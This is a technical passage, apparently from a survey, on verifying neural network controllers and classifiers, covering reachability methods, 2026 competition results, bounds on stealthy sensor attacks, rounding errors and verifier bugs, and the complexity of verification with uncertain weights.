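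Linear bounds preserve the link between u and x. If the lower line of each ReLU has slope ½, they place u within r/4 of −0.5x, so the bound on x' is 0.75r + 1. The tool still adds an error at every step, but the loop now shrinks earlier errors enough to keep the total bounded. The enclosures approach 4 without passing it, so the proof succeeds. With a slope of 1, they approach the true limit of 2.

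The shape of the sets causes a second kind of error, called the wrapping effect. If a system's state turns by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, a square of possible states turns without growing. But a tool that can store only upright boxes has to draw a box around the tilted square, and this box is √2 times as wide. Each step does the same to the larger box, so after 20 steps the enclosure is 1,024 times as wide as the real set. Manganaris and colleagues note that this effect often made errors compound rapidly in methods that just connected a network analyser to an existing tool for physical systems.

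### Taylor models, polynomial zonotopes and splitting

Both problems come from losing information about how quantities depend on each other. A Taylor model keeps much of this information by writing each state variable as a polynomial in the starting values, plus a small interval that covers the error. Terms that depend on the same starting value can then cancel, even many steps later.

Polynomial zonotopes do something similar for sets. Ordinary zonotopes have straight sides, but polynomial zonotopes also allow products of their coefficients, so they can describe curved sets such as the points (a, a²) with a in [−1, 1]. Sums and products of these sets can be computed exactly. Other functions, such as the S-shaped sigmoid in many controllers, need a polynomial approximation with an error bound.

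The choice of polynomial matters once the sets are wide. A Taylor polynomial is very accurate near one point but can be useless further away. For example, the Taylor series of 1/(1 + x²) around zero diverges for every x beyond 1. Xie and Alanwar replaced Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which fit a function over a whole interval, and kept everything else the same. They tested both on TORA, a benchmark in which a rotating weight has to steady a cart on a spring.

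An enclosure can seem usable for half a run and become too wide to be useful a few steps later. With the published starting ranges, the Taylor and Chebyshev enclosures agreed to eight digits. With ranges 82 times as wide, they differed by at most 10% for the first five steps. The Taylor enclosure was then 1.7 times as wide as the Chebyshev enclosure at step 7, 2.2 times at step 8 and 3.6 times at step 9, and at step 10 it passed the limit at which the tool stops. The Chebyshev enclosure stayed within that limit for all ten steps, though it was about eight times as wide as the true set.

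Better polynomials don't eliminate the wrapping effect. On another family of loops, Xie and Alanwar found that the true sets stayed small and eventually shrank to a point, while both kinds of enclosure exploded once the box carried from step to step was about 1 wide.

The simplest remedy is to split the starting set, as verifiers split the inputs of a single network. But the verifier must run the whole loop for each piece, and the number of pieces can again grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a TORA controller built from ReLUs, the tool JuliaReach needed 240 pieces.

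### Working backwards

Forward analysis follows the system from its starting states, while backward analysis finds the states that lead to a target. When there are disturbances, backward analysis can find either the states that lead to the target under every possible disturbance or those that lead to it under at least one. Suppose the target is to be within 1.5 of the lane's centre after one step. A car that starts anywhere within 1 of the centre will reach the target in any wind, and one that starts anywhere within 5 may reach it if the wind is favourable.

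*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses both the set of states that must lead to a given region and the set of states that may lead there. A system is sure to reach its goal if every starting state is in the goal's "must" set, so an approximation of that set can omit states but can't include extra ones. It is sure to avoid danger if no starting state is in the dangerous region's "may" set, so an approximation of that set can include extra states but can't omit any.

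Working backwards from a network's outputs to its inputs is hard because different inputs can give the same output. A ReLU, for example, turns every negative number into zero, so a zero output shows only that the input was zero or negative. The resulting sets can be very loose. On a problem with six state variables, an earlier method's backward enclosure had about 2,900 times the volume of the one that Akinwande and colleagues computed.

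They therefore work forwards through most of the run and backwards through only the last few steps, and the proof is complete if the two sets fit together where they meet. For a simple car model with their largest controller, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to prove both that the car reaches its goal and that it avoids danger, while the combination took 793 seconds. The combination was slower on TORA, taking 26 seconds instead of 3, and it roughly doubled the time for the two proofs on the six-variable problem.

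### Removing the time limit

All of these proofs cover only a fixed number of steps, so a flowpipe that is safe for five seconds doesn't show that the system is safe in the sixth. An invariant set removes this limit. Once we check that no single step can take the system out of the set, we know that a system that starts inside it will stay there at every later step.

A common way to find such a set is to use a Lyapunov function V, which acts like a measure of distance from the desired state. For a system without disturbances, Li and colleagues require V to be zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. The states with V below some value then form an invariant set, if they all lie in the region where these conditions hold. A verifier can check that V decreases as it would check any other inequality about a network, by bounding the change in V over the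 whole region. In practice, it has to allow a small tolerance near the desired state, where the change approaches zero.

With disturbances, V can't fall everywhere. If V is the car's distance from the centre, the wind can raise it near the centre, but V always falls when the car is more than 2 away, because half the distance plus 1 is then less than the distance. So every interval [−c, c] with c ≥ 2 is invariant.

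This approach avoids the build-up of errors. Finding V is difficult, though, and if one candidate fails the check, another might work. The check must also succeed throughout the region, even at states the system would never visit.

Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, study which states allow a system to stay within its limits forever under some choice of commands. Their network is part of the model of the physical system, where it corrects an approximate formula. They divide the state space into boxes and sort these into three groups: boxes from which the system can provably stay within its limits, boxes from which it provably can't, and undecided ones. The first group is a guaranteed inner approximation of the largest set of such states, and adding the undecided boxes gives an outer one. This shows what a good controller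 could do, but a particular trained controller may still let the system leave the set. The model also doesn't include disturbances.

### What the tools achieved in 2026

ARCH-COMP compares tools for this kind of problem every year. In its 2026 category for neural controllers, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. A fifth tool, NNV, had taken part in 2025 (Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 category report*, 2025). Sasaki and colleagues found that the four tools solved essentially the same instances in both years, although JuliaReach had become several times faster on some of them.

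The networks are much smaller than those in VNN-COMP, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. This table shows how many seconds each tool took to complete a proof on some of the benchmarks. A dash means the report lists no result.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | no answer | 67 | 825 | – |
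| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | no answer | – |
| Spacecraft docking | no answer | – | no answer | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 | 135 | no answer | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the motion, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its command continuously. On a single-pendulum task, immrax found a violation under that assumption, while the other three tools proved the system safe with a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. These results don't conflict, because the timing of the controller's updates can change whether the system is safe.

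CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found violations for the airplane benchmark and for the double pendulum's "more robust" controller, which must meet a stricter specification than the pendulum's other controller. When a simulation in CORA leaves the safe set, CORA repeats the run with reachability analysis, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors.

Frequent control steps seem to make proofs harder. In the cart-pole benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart by acting 500 times, once every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, so its proof covers less than 3% of the original starting set by volume.

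### Spacecraft docking

The docking benchmark is still unsolved, although its equations of motion are linear and its network has only two hidden layers of 256 neurons. One spacecraft approaches another, and the state consists of its position and velocity in a plane. For 40 seconds, with one command per second, its speed must satisfy

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

in metres and seconds. The craft starts 70 to 106 metres away along each axis, with a velocity between −0.28 and 0.28 along each axis.

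CORA's simulated runs look stable, but its enclosure grows until it is useless, and the tool returns no result after 95 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, the only nonlinear specification in the competition. The craft can also start just under that limit. At the nearest corner of the starting set, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the highest starting speed is 0.396. An enclosure that overestimates this starting speed by 2% breaks the limit.

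JuliaReach proves the property in about seven seconds if the velocity range is halved along both axes. The fastest starting speed is then 0.198 metres per second, which is within the limit at any distance. But this covers only a quarter of the original starting states. For the other three quarters, the evidence that the controller is safe comes from simulations. Random starting points rarely fall near the corner with the smallest margin, so the simulations are least informative there.

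### The quadrotor and the navigation task

The quadrotor has 12 state variables. Six of them start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the controller has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove it only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004. This is a hundredth of each range, so covering the original set this way would take 10¹² proofs.

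CORA's success here doesn't make it the best tool in general. It did not solve the double pendulum, which the other two tools solved by splitting. A missing proof is often due more to a poor match between tool and problem than to the controller.

Training a network on whole sets of states makes it much easier to analyse, as certified training does for image classifiers. In the navigation task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. Its two controllers have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but the developers trained the standard one on individual states and the other on sets. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard controller, and about 2 seconds for the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the set-trained one.

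### From chance disturbances to an opponent

Few of these benchmarks include any disturbance. One exception is a unicycle-like car whose acceleration has an error of up to 0.0001. JuliaReach treats this error as unknown but constant during a run, so its proof doesn't cover an opponent who varies the error during the run.

In VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the safety result can depend on which disturbance is assumed. The system issues advice every second, and the pilot can usually follow it with one of several accelerations. The specification covers every possible sequence of choices, but the organisers let tools assume that the pilot follows one fixed rule. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the one that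 brings the aircraft closer together.

So an analysis that covers an opponent has to allow every sequence of disturbances within the stated range. Forward analysis can do this by adding the whole range at each step, as in the car example. Justifying the range is harder, because someone who tampers with a sensor can make it report any number.

### Sensor attacks that stay hidden

Control theorists found a limit in the attacker's wish to remain undetected. Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in *Integrity attacks on cyber-physical systems*, characterised the states that such an attacker can reach. Murguia, van de Wouw and Ruths (2017), in *Reachable sets of hidden CPS sensor attacks*, then developed tools to bound this set and to make it smaller by design. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment under computer control.)

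The detector relies on an estimator, a program that tracks the state and predicts each sensor reading. The difference between the actual and the predicted reading is the residual. The common chi-squared detector raises an alarm when the squared residual, scaled by its normal variation, exceeds a threshold. To avoid an alarm, an attacker must choose false readings that keep this value from exceeding the threshold.

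This turns an unlimited attack into a bounded disturbance. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, write the estimation error, the true state minus the estimated one, in a form equivalent to

next error = F × error − L × residual + noise,

where F describes how the physical system evolves on its own and L sets how strongly the estimator corrects itself. The false reading doesn't appear separately, because it acts only through the residual.

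The rest resembles the search for a Lyapunov function. A program looks for a measure of size V, built from squares and products of the variables, such that

next V ≤ aV + c, with a between 0 and 1,

for every residual and noise value within the limits. The effect of the starting state then fades, and in the long run V can't exceed c/(1 − a). The states with V up to this value form an ellipsoid, which is an ellipse if there are two variables. Once a is fixed, finding the smallest such ellipsoid is a convex problem that standard software can solve, so the program tries a range of values for a. Since the controller acts on the estimate, the same kind of calculation can also bound the physical state.

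With a single variable, if the error halves at every step and the hidden attack and noise together add at most D each time, the error stays within 2D. If it shrinks only to nine tenths of its size, the bound is 10D. If it doesn't shrink by itself, there is no bound. Murguia and Ruths prove that the set of reachable states is unbounded if the physical system is unstable without control, even if the controller normally keeps it stable. Lane keeping is a borderline case that also has no bound, because a car that isn't steering back stays off-centre, so small hidden errors in its position sensor can add up without limit.

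### What the ellipsoid assumes

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but enlarges the ellipsoid, because a hidden attacker has more room. For one sensor with normally distributed noise, a false-alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold at about 1.96 standard deviations. A rate of 1% raises it to about 2.58, which gives the attacker about 30% more room.

The bound also depends on what counts as a "hidden" attack. *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems* (Murguia, Shames and colleagues, 2018) considers attacks that never raise an alarm and assumes all noise has a known maximum, so the ellipsoid is a strict guarantee. Murguia and Ruths object that a real detector raises occasional false alarms, so complete silence would itself be suspicious. Their attacker keeps the alarm rate exactly at its normal level, while the 2017 paper with van de Wouw lets the rate change slightly.

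This is more realistic, but it weakens the result. An attacker who may cause some alarms can make the residual arbitrarily large when they occur, and Gaussian noise has no maximum either, so no bounded set contains every possible state. Murguia and Ruths instead set limits that the residual and the noise each stay within with a chosen probability at every step. They then bound the errors that can arise while both stay within their limits. If that probability is 95% and the steps are independent, the residual alone has less than a 1% chance of staying within its limit for 100 steps in a row. Exceeding a limit once may not push the error out of the ellipsoid, but the bound no longer guarantees that the error stays inside.

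Even so, the ellipsoids are useful for comparing designs. Murguia, Shames and colleagues measure a system's vulnerability by the ellipsoid's volume and its distance from critical states. If the ellipsoid doesn't touch any critical state, no hidden attack of the assumed kind can reach one. They can also repeat the calculation for different sets of compromised sensors to find which sensors most need protection, then redesign the controller and detector to shrink the ellipsoid while preserving normal performance. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) has a similar aim. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) also derives an ellipsoid for the commands, so a monitor can check whether the current command lies inside it. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025)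 addresses the case where the true distribution of the noise is unknown.

The bounds of Murguia et al. also require a linear system with a known model, so they don't apply directly to the neural controllers in ARCH-COMP. Murguia et al. assume that the attacker changes only sensor readings, not the commands or the detector. However, Murguia and Ruths assume that the attacker knows the whole system and controls every sensor, which makes their bound conservative. None of these bounds applies to an attacker who doesn't mind being detected. The damage then depends on how quickly somebody responds to the alarm, and the ellipsoid shows only where the system may be when the alarm sounds.

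## Do the proofs hold for the system that is actually deployed?

All the enclosures so far were computed for mathematical models. The network in these models computes with exact numbers, but a deployed network rounds them. The models also describe the car or spacecraft with equations that the real vehicle follows only roughly. The verifier is itself a program and may contain bugs. For any of these reasons, a deployed system can be unsafe even though a verifier has reported a proof of safety.

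### Rounding

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of digits, and round after almost every operation. Rounding can break even a very simple property. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 but about 0.93749994 for a very slightly larger input.

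Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 4 + 4 + 2 + 1000 − 1000. From left to right it gets 8, 10, 1010 and 10, which is correct. If it starts with 1000, adding 4 gives 1004, which rounds back to 1000. The other 4 and the 2 are lost in the same way, so subtracting 1000 leaves 0. Real formats keep more digits, but networks add far more terms. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once, and with parallel processing it can vary from run to run.

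*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would give with exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if they contain every output the network can produce in the environment where it is deployed.

Interval methods can be sound in theory but not in practice. A careful implementation rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, a verifier that adds from left to right never needs to round, so it returns [10, 10]. This interval contains the exact answer but not the 0 that the deployed computer may return. A verifier that starts with 1000 gets [0, 30], which contains both.

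Szász and colleagues prove that the lower bound is always valid if the verifier adds the terms in an order that gives the lowest possible floating-point result, and the upper bound is always valid if it uses an order that gives the highest. They also show that for some inputs and some verifier orders, the interval misses an output that the deployed system could produce if it may add in any order. Sorting the terms from largest to smallest doesn't fix this, and they suspect that finding the right orders is NP-hard. Linear bounds and zonotopes have the same weakness, because they reduce to interval arithmetic for a sum of constants.

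They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, using digit classifiers they had designed to behave differently in different computing environments. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another classified 0.11% correctly when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten at a time.

All ten configurations gave false proofs for a precision-sensitive network and for the hardest of three networks sensitive to the order of addition. All ten handled the easiest of those three correctly, and four also handled the middle one, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck. The hardest network never misbehaved in the eight environments they tried, although some order of addition would make it do so. These results show what a malicious supplier could hide from a verifier, but they provide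 little evidence about how often rounding matters in networks that nobody has tampered with.

### What it costs to allow for rounding

Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2020, when *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* presented efficient ways to find inputs that refute the proofs of two verifiers. Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) measured how much rounding matters for ordinary networks and how much is lost by allowing for it.

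The method relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes one class's lead over another by at most L × d. If the winning class leads every other class by more than L × ε, no change of size ε or less can alter the answer. L is usually an overestimate, so the check has some slack, which might be enough to absorb the rounding.

The proofs can fail when the deployed network rounds its calculations. Murray examined a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. For three ordinary image classifiers, a search found false certificates, but only for input changes of about two millionths or less. At the usual sizes, it found none among the real test images. The search found more false certificates for networks whose weights an attacker had chosen. It refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for one such network and 370,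 or 7.9%, for another, though both networks had lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Rounding therefore seems to be a minor problem for honestly trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, but a serious one for networks from an untrusted source.

Murray solves this by requiring a lead of more than L × ε + R, where R bounds the effect of rounding for every input within ε. Increasing L instead would not work, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies.

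| Images | Lipschitz check, exact arithmetic | Lipschitz check, 32-bit | Lipschitz check, 32-bit with measurements | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
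| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

The version with measurements also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic to find the actual size of the rounding errors, which allows a smaller R. GPUPoly is part of an older verifier, ERAN, and its 32-bit figures are too favorable because they omit some of the rounding. The two tools also cover different sets of input changes, so the fairest comparison is between exact and 32-bit results for the same tool.

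The allowance doesn't reduce the number of images certified in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic neither tool certifies any. This is a serious limitation because specialised AI chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. Murray's certifier also handles only fully connected ReLU networks and doesn't yet model hardware-specific shortcuts. A proof assistant has checked the theory behind it, but the program that produced these results is ordinary Python that hasn't been proved correct.

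Most leading tools don't account for rounding errors. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among those that assume exact arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT accounts for rounding errors in its own calculations when it runs on a CPU, but this alone doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

Another option is to verify the network's program code, which specifies the number format and the order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs, the largest containing a network with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong.

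A simpler approach may be to control the deployment environment. Szász and colleagues point out that if the deployed system always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules, interval bounds that follow them exactly are practically sound. The proof then applies only to that setup, and changing the chip or software library may require a new proof.

### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming mistake. Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof may go unnoticed until somebody finds a real counterexample. At VNN-COMP 2023, the tool Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers, and no participant found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

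Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test whether verification tools report false proofs. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then searched for counterexamples with strong versions of the standard gradient-based attacks, and kept only the 206 planted points that these attacks missed. If a tool reports a proof for a case containing one of these points, the proof must be wrong. The benchmark also includes cases with no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

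Three well-known tools gave false proofs. On two networks with average pooling, which replaces small patches of an image with their averages, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT "proved" all ten false properties when they split on neurons. Both use the auto_LiRPA library, which was written as if the patches always lay side by side without gaps or overlaps. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs in 29 of 30 cases on three other networks, and the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT gave no false proofs.

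The shared bug shows that agreement between tools can be weaker evidence when they share code. SuperSimple and the closed-loop tool CROWN-Reach also build on auto_LiRPA. A clean result on SoundnessBench is limited evidence too, because its networks have at most 75 inputs and it can reveal only the bugs its examples trigger.

VNN-COMP has adopted a version of SoundnessBench. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench property was false, so a verifier that reported a proof probably had a bug. In 2026, only some of the properties had planted counterexamples. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 100 logic formulas into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the right answer is known for all 100.

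Most other benchmarks have no known answers. For the vision transformers, the proposers removed images for which a search could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound tools. Nobody refuted ACT's 200 proofs there, but this is less reassuring given the removed images.

### Errors in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report the following errors in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026:

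| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The other five tools had none. The first column combines wrong answers with cases where a tool reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one, so it doesn't show how many proofs were false. Agate's developer, for example, blames a last-minute bug that invalidated the counterexamples in its output.

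A low error count doesn't show that a tool is sound either. SobolBox estimates the output range from sampled inputs and reports a proof if that range contains no violation. The estimate can leave out outputs the system can produce, and the tool's developer calls such answers unsound. The competition still credited it with 204 proofs and recorded only two errors. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go uncounted if no tool finds one.

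The 2026 organisers also changed what makes a counterexample valid. Earlier editions accepted small violations of the constraints to allow for rounding, but such a tolerance can change the property being checked. Suppose a network returns its input x, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 1. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, a tool could submit x = 1.0001 as a counterexample. The proof and the counterexample would then both count as correct, because the counterexample lies outside the range the proof covers.

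Under the new rule, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software, and the counterexample is fully valid only if the output also violates the property exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't be used against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, since their reference run also rounds its numbers and borderline cases may give different results on another computer.

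### Proofs that another program can check

Testing can expose a faulty verifier but can't show that a particular proof is right. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving the verifier itself correct as close to infeasible, because such programs are so large and complex. The alternative is for the verifier to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. This helps only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees.

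Marabou can produce such proofs. Each one is a tree that records how the tool split the problem into cases, with a short argument at the end of every branch. The argument uses Farkas' lemma, which implies that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction. For example, a network might compute max(x, y) for inputs between 0 and 1, and the property to prove might be that its output stays below 1.1. In the branch where the output is x, a counterexample would need both x ≥ 1.1 and −x ≥ −1. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 0.1, which is impossible. The verifier had to search for the weights in the sum, but the checker is given them and only has to do the arithmetic.

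The checker also has to be trustworthy. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect it too. Researchers have written another checker in Imandra, a language that allows exact calculation and a formal proof that the checker is correct.

These proofs take up a lot of memory, and the verifier has to switch off some of its optimisations to produce them, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). The paper proposes proving the property for a smaller network and then proving that this network's outputs enclose those of the original. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes steps that the final proof doesn't need. This cut the average proof size by 37% to 82% and the average checking time by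 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

According to *PICID* (2025), only one formally verified checker appears to exist, and it is limited to small networks because it doesn't support basic optimisations that verifiers use. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require checkable proofs, although Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. Even a checked proof about exact arithmetic doesn't rule out rounding errors in deployment, as the false certificates from the formally verified certifier show.

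### When the model is wrong

For a closed loop, the proof also depends on how well the model describes the physical system and the controller's timing. In ARCH-COMP's single-pendulum task, the pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians, and the network has to keep the angle between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds until 1 second. The network met this requirement with a new command every 0.05 seconds but not with continuous updates. Sasaki and colleagues report that with continuous updates, a pendulum that starts with the largest angle and speed is still outside the required range at 0.5 seconds.

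A correct proof about a controller that updates continuously may not hold for a deployed version that updates at intervals. Suppose a car steers towards the centre of its lane at a speed, in metres per second, of three times its distance from the centre in metres. If it updates this speed continuously, it always approaches the centre. If it updates only once a second, a car at distance x moves 3x towards the centre and ends up 2x away on the other side, so its distance from the centre doubles every second.

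Reachset conformance checking, described earlier, can detect some models that are too narrow. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) explains that full conformance covers every possible test case, not just the recorded ones, and that this is exactly the condition needed to transfer safety properties from the model to the real system. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses conformant models to enclose the real system's reachable set.

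Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real machine, so engineers compare the model with measurements. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) does this for robots that touch objects. It looks for the model parameters and disturbance ranges that give the smallest reachable sets that still contain all the measurements.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes reachset conformance, which checks each moment separately, from the stricter trace conformance, which requires the model to reproduce each measured run as a whole. In the earlier example, the model's car halves its distance from the centre at every step while the wind pushes it by up to 1. A real car might start at the centre and be at −1 after one step and 1.5 after two. Both values lie in the model's reachable sets,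 [−1, 1] and [−1.5, 1.5], so the run passes the reachset test. It fails the trace test because the model's car can get no further than 0.5 in one step from −1. Reachset conformance is enough to show that a car never hits the kerb, but a requirement that links several moments, such as returning to the centre soon after a gust, may need trace conformance.

Making the reachable sets as small as possible tightens the proofs, but it also leaves the least margin for anything the recordings missed. Suppose the wind in the recordings never pushed harder than 0.8, and engineers fitted the model to that limit. The modelled car always stays within 1.6 of the centre, so a kerb at 1.8 appears to be out of reach. Four pushes of 1 in a row would take the real car to 1.875, past the kerb.

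## Can the effect of corrupted weights be bounded by proof?

The methods described so far let the input vary but treat the weights as fixed. However, a hardware fault or an attacker can flip a bit in the memory that stores the weights, and in analog chips the weights are physical components that never quite match their design values. To cover these cases, an enclosure must contain the outputs of every network the fault model allows, for every allowed input.

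### Unknown weights multiply unknown values

A neuron multiplies each incoming value x by a weight w. The product is linear in x if w is a known number, but not if both are unknown. Each layer adds another unknown factor, so the output of a chain of ten neurons with uncertain weights contains the product of ten unknown weights and an unknown input.

Linear bound propagation picks the lower or upper line for each ReLU according to the sign of its weight. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) points out that if a weight's interval includes zero, its sign is ambiguous and doesn't determine which line to use. The paper extends CROWN to such cases by carrying intervals for the coefficients too.

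Methods that work well for uncertain inputs may work badly for uncertain weights. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) compared two approaches. One often outperformed the other when only the inputs were uncertain, but did much worse on precision, time and memory when the weights and biases were uncertain too.

### A network that encodes equations

In a network with no activation functions, every neuron outputs its weighted sum. If the weights are known, verifying the network is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time.

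Now fix the input at 1 and let two weights, a and q, lie anywhere between 1/2 and 2. One neuron outputs a and another outputs q. A third multiplies the first neuron's value by the same weight q, which gives qa. Suppose the system is in danger exactly when

qa = 1 and a + q = 2.2.

The first condition gives q = 1/a, so the second becomes a² − 2.2a + 1 = 0. The solutions are 1.1 ± √0.21, or about 0.64 and 1.56. Both are in the allowed range, so a fault can put the system in danger. Although the network has no ReLU, the verifier had to solve a quadratic equation with irrational solutions.

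Larger networks can encode much larger systems of equations. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) uses this kind of construction to show how hard verification with uncertain weights can be. The benchmark for this difficulty is the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that a computer can quickly translate into this one. A problem is complete for ∃ℝ if it belongs to the class and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it.

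∃ℝ contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. In both classes, a "yes" answer is easy to check with the right hint. For NP, the hint must be short enough to write down. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) explains that for ∃ℝ the hint may consist of real numbers, and the checker is an idealised computer that calculates with them exactly. A real computer may have no practical way to write such a hint down. For training, the hint is a full set of weights that brings the error below a target. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) reports that training is complete for ∃ℝ even for fully connected ReLU networks with only two inputs and two outputs.

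Wurm proves that deciding whether some allowed weights and input can produce a specified bad output is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, even for networks without activation functions. Uncertain weights can therefore make a problem NP-hard that is easy when the weights are known. More precise components don't remove the difficulty, because the result still holds if the allowed error in each weight shrinks as any fixed power of the number of parameters.

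The matching safety question is whether every allowed combination of weights and inputs keeps the output safe. For ReLU networks, Wurm proves that this is complete for ∀ℝ, the class built on the universal theory of the reals. That theory concerns whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. The proof again builds absolute values from pairs of ReLUs. In the small example, a ReLU network can output

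h = |qa − 1| + |a + q − 2.2|,

and the system is safe if h is above zero for every allowed a and q. Here it isn't, because h is zero at the two solutions.

This means toolmakers cannot simply add the weights as unknowns to the integer programs that exact verifiers use. Wurm points out that no encoding of reasonable size can work for all such problems unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

### What the worst case leaves open

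These results are about the hardest networks. A particular trained network may still be easy to verify, just as some instances of NP-complete problems are easy to solve. A loose enclosure can also be enough.

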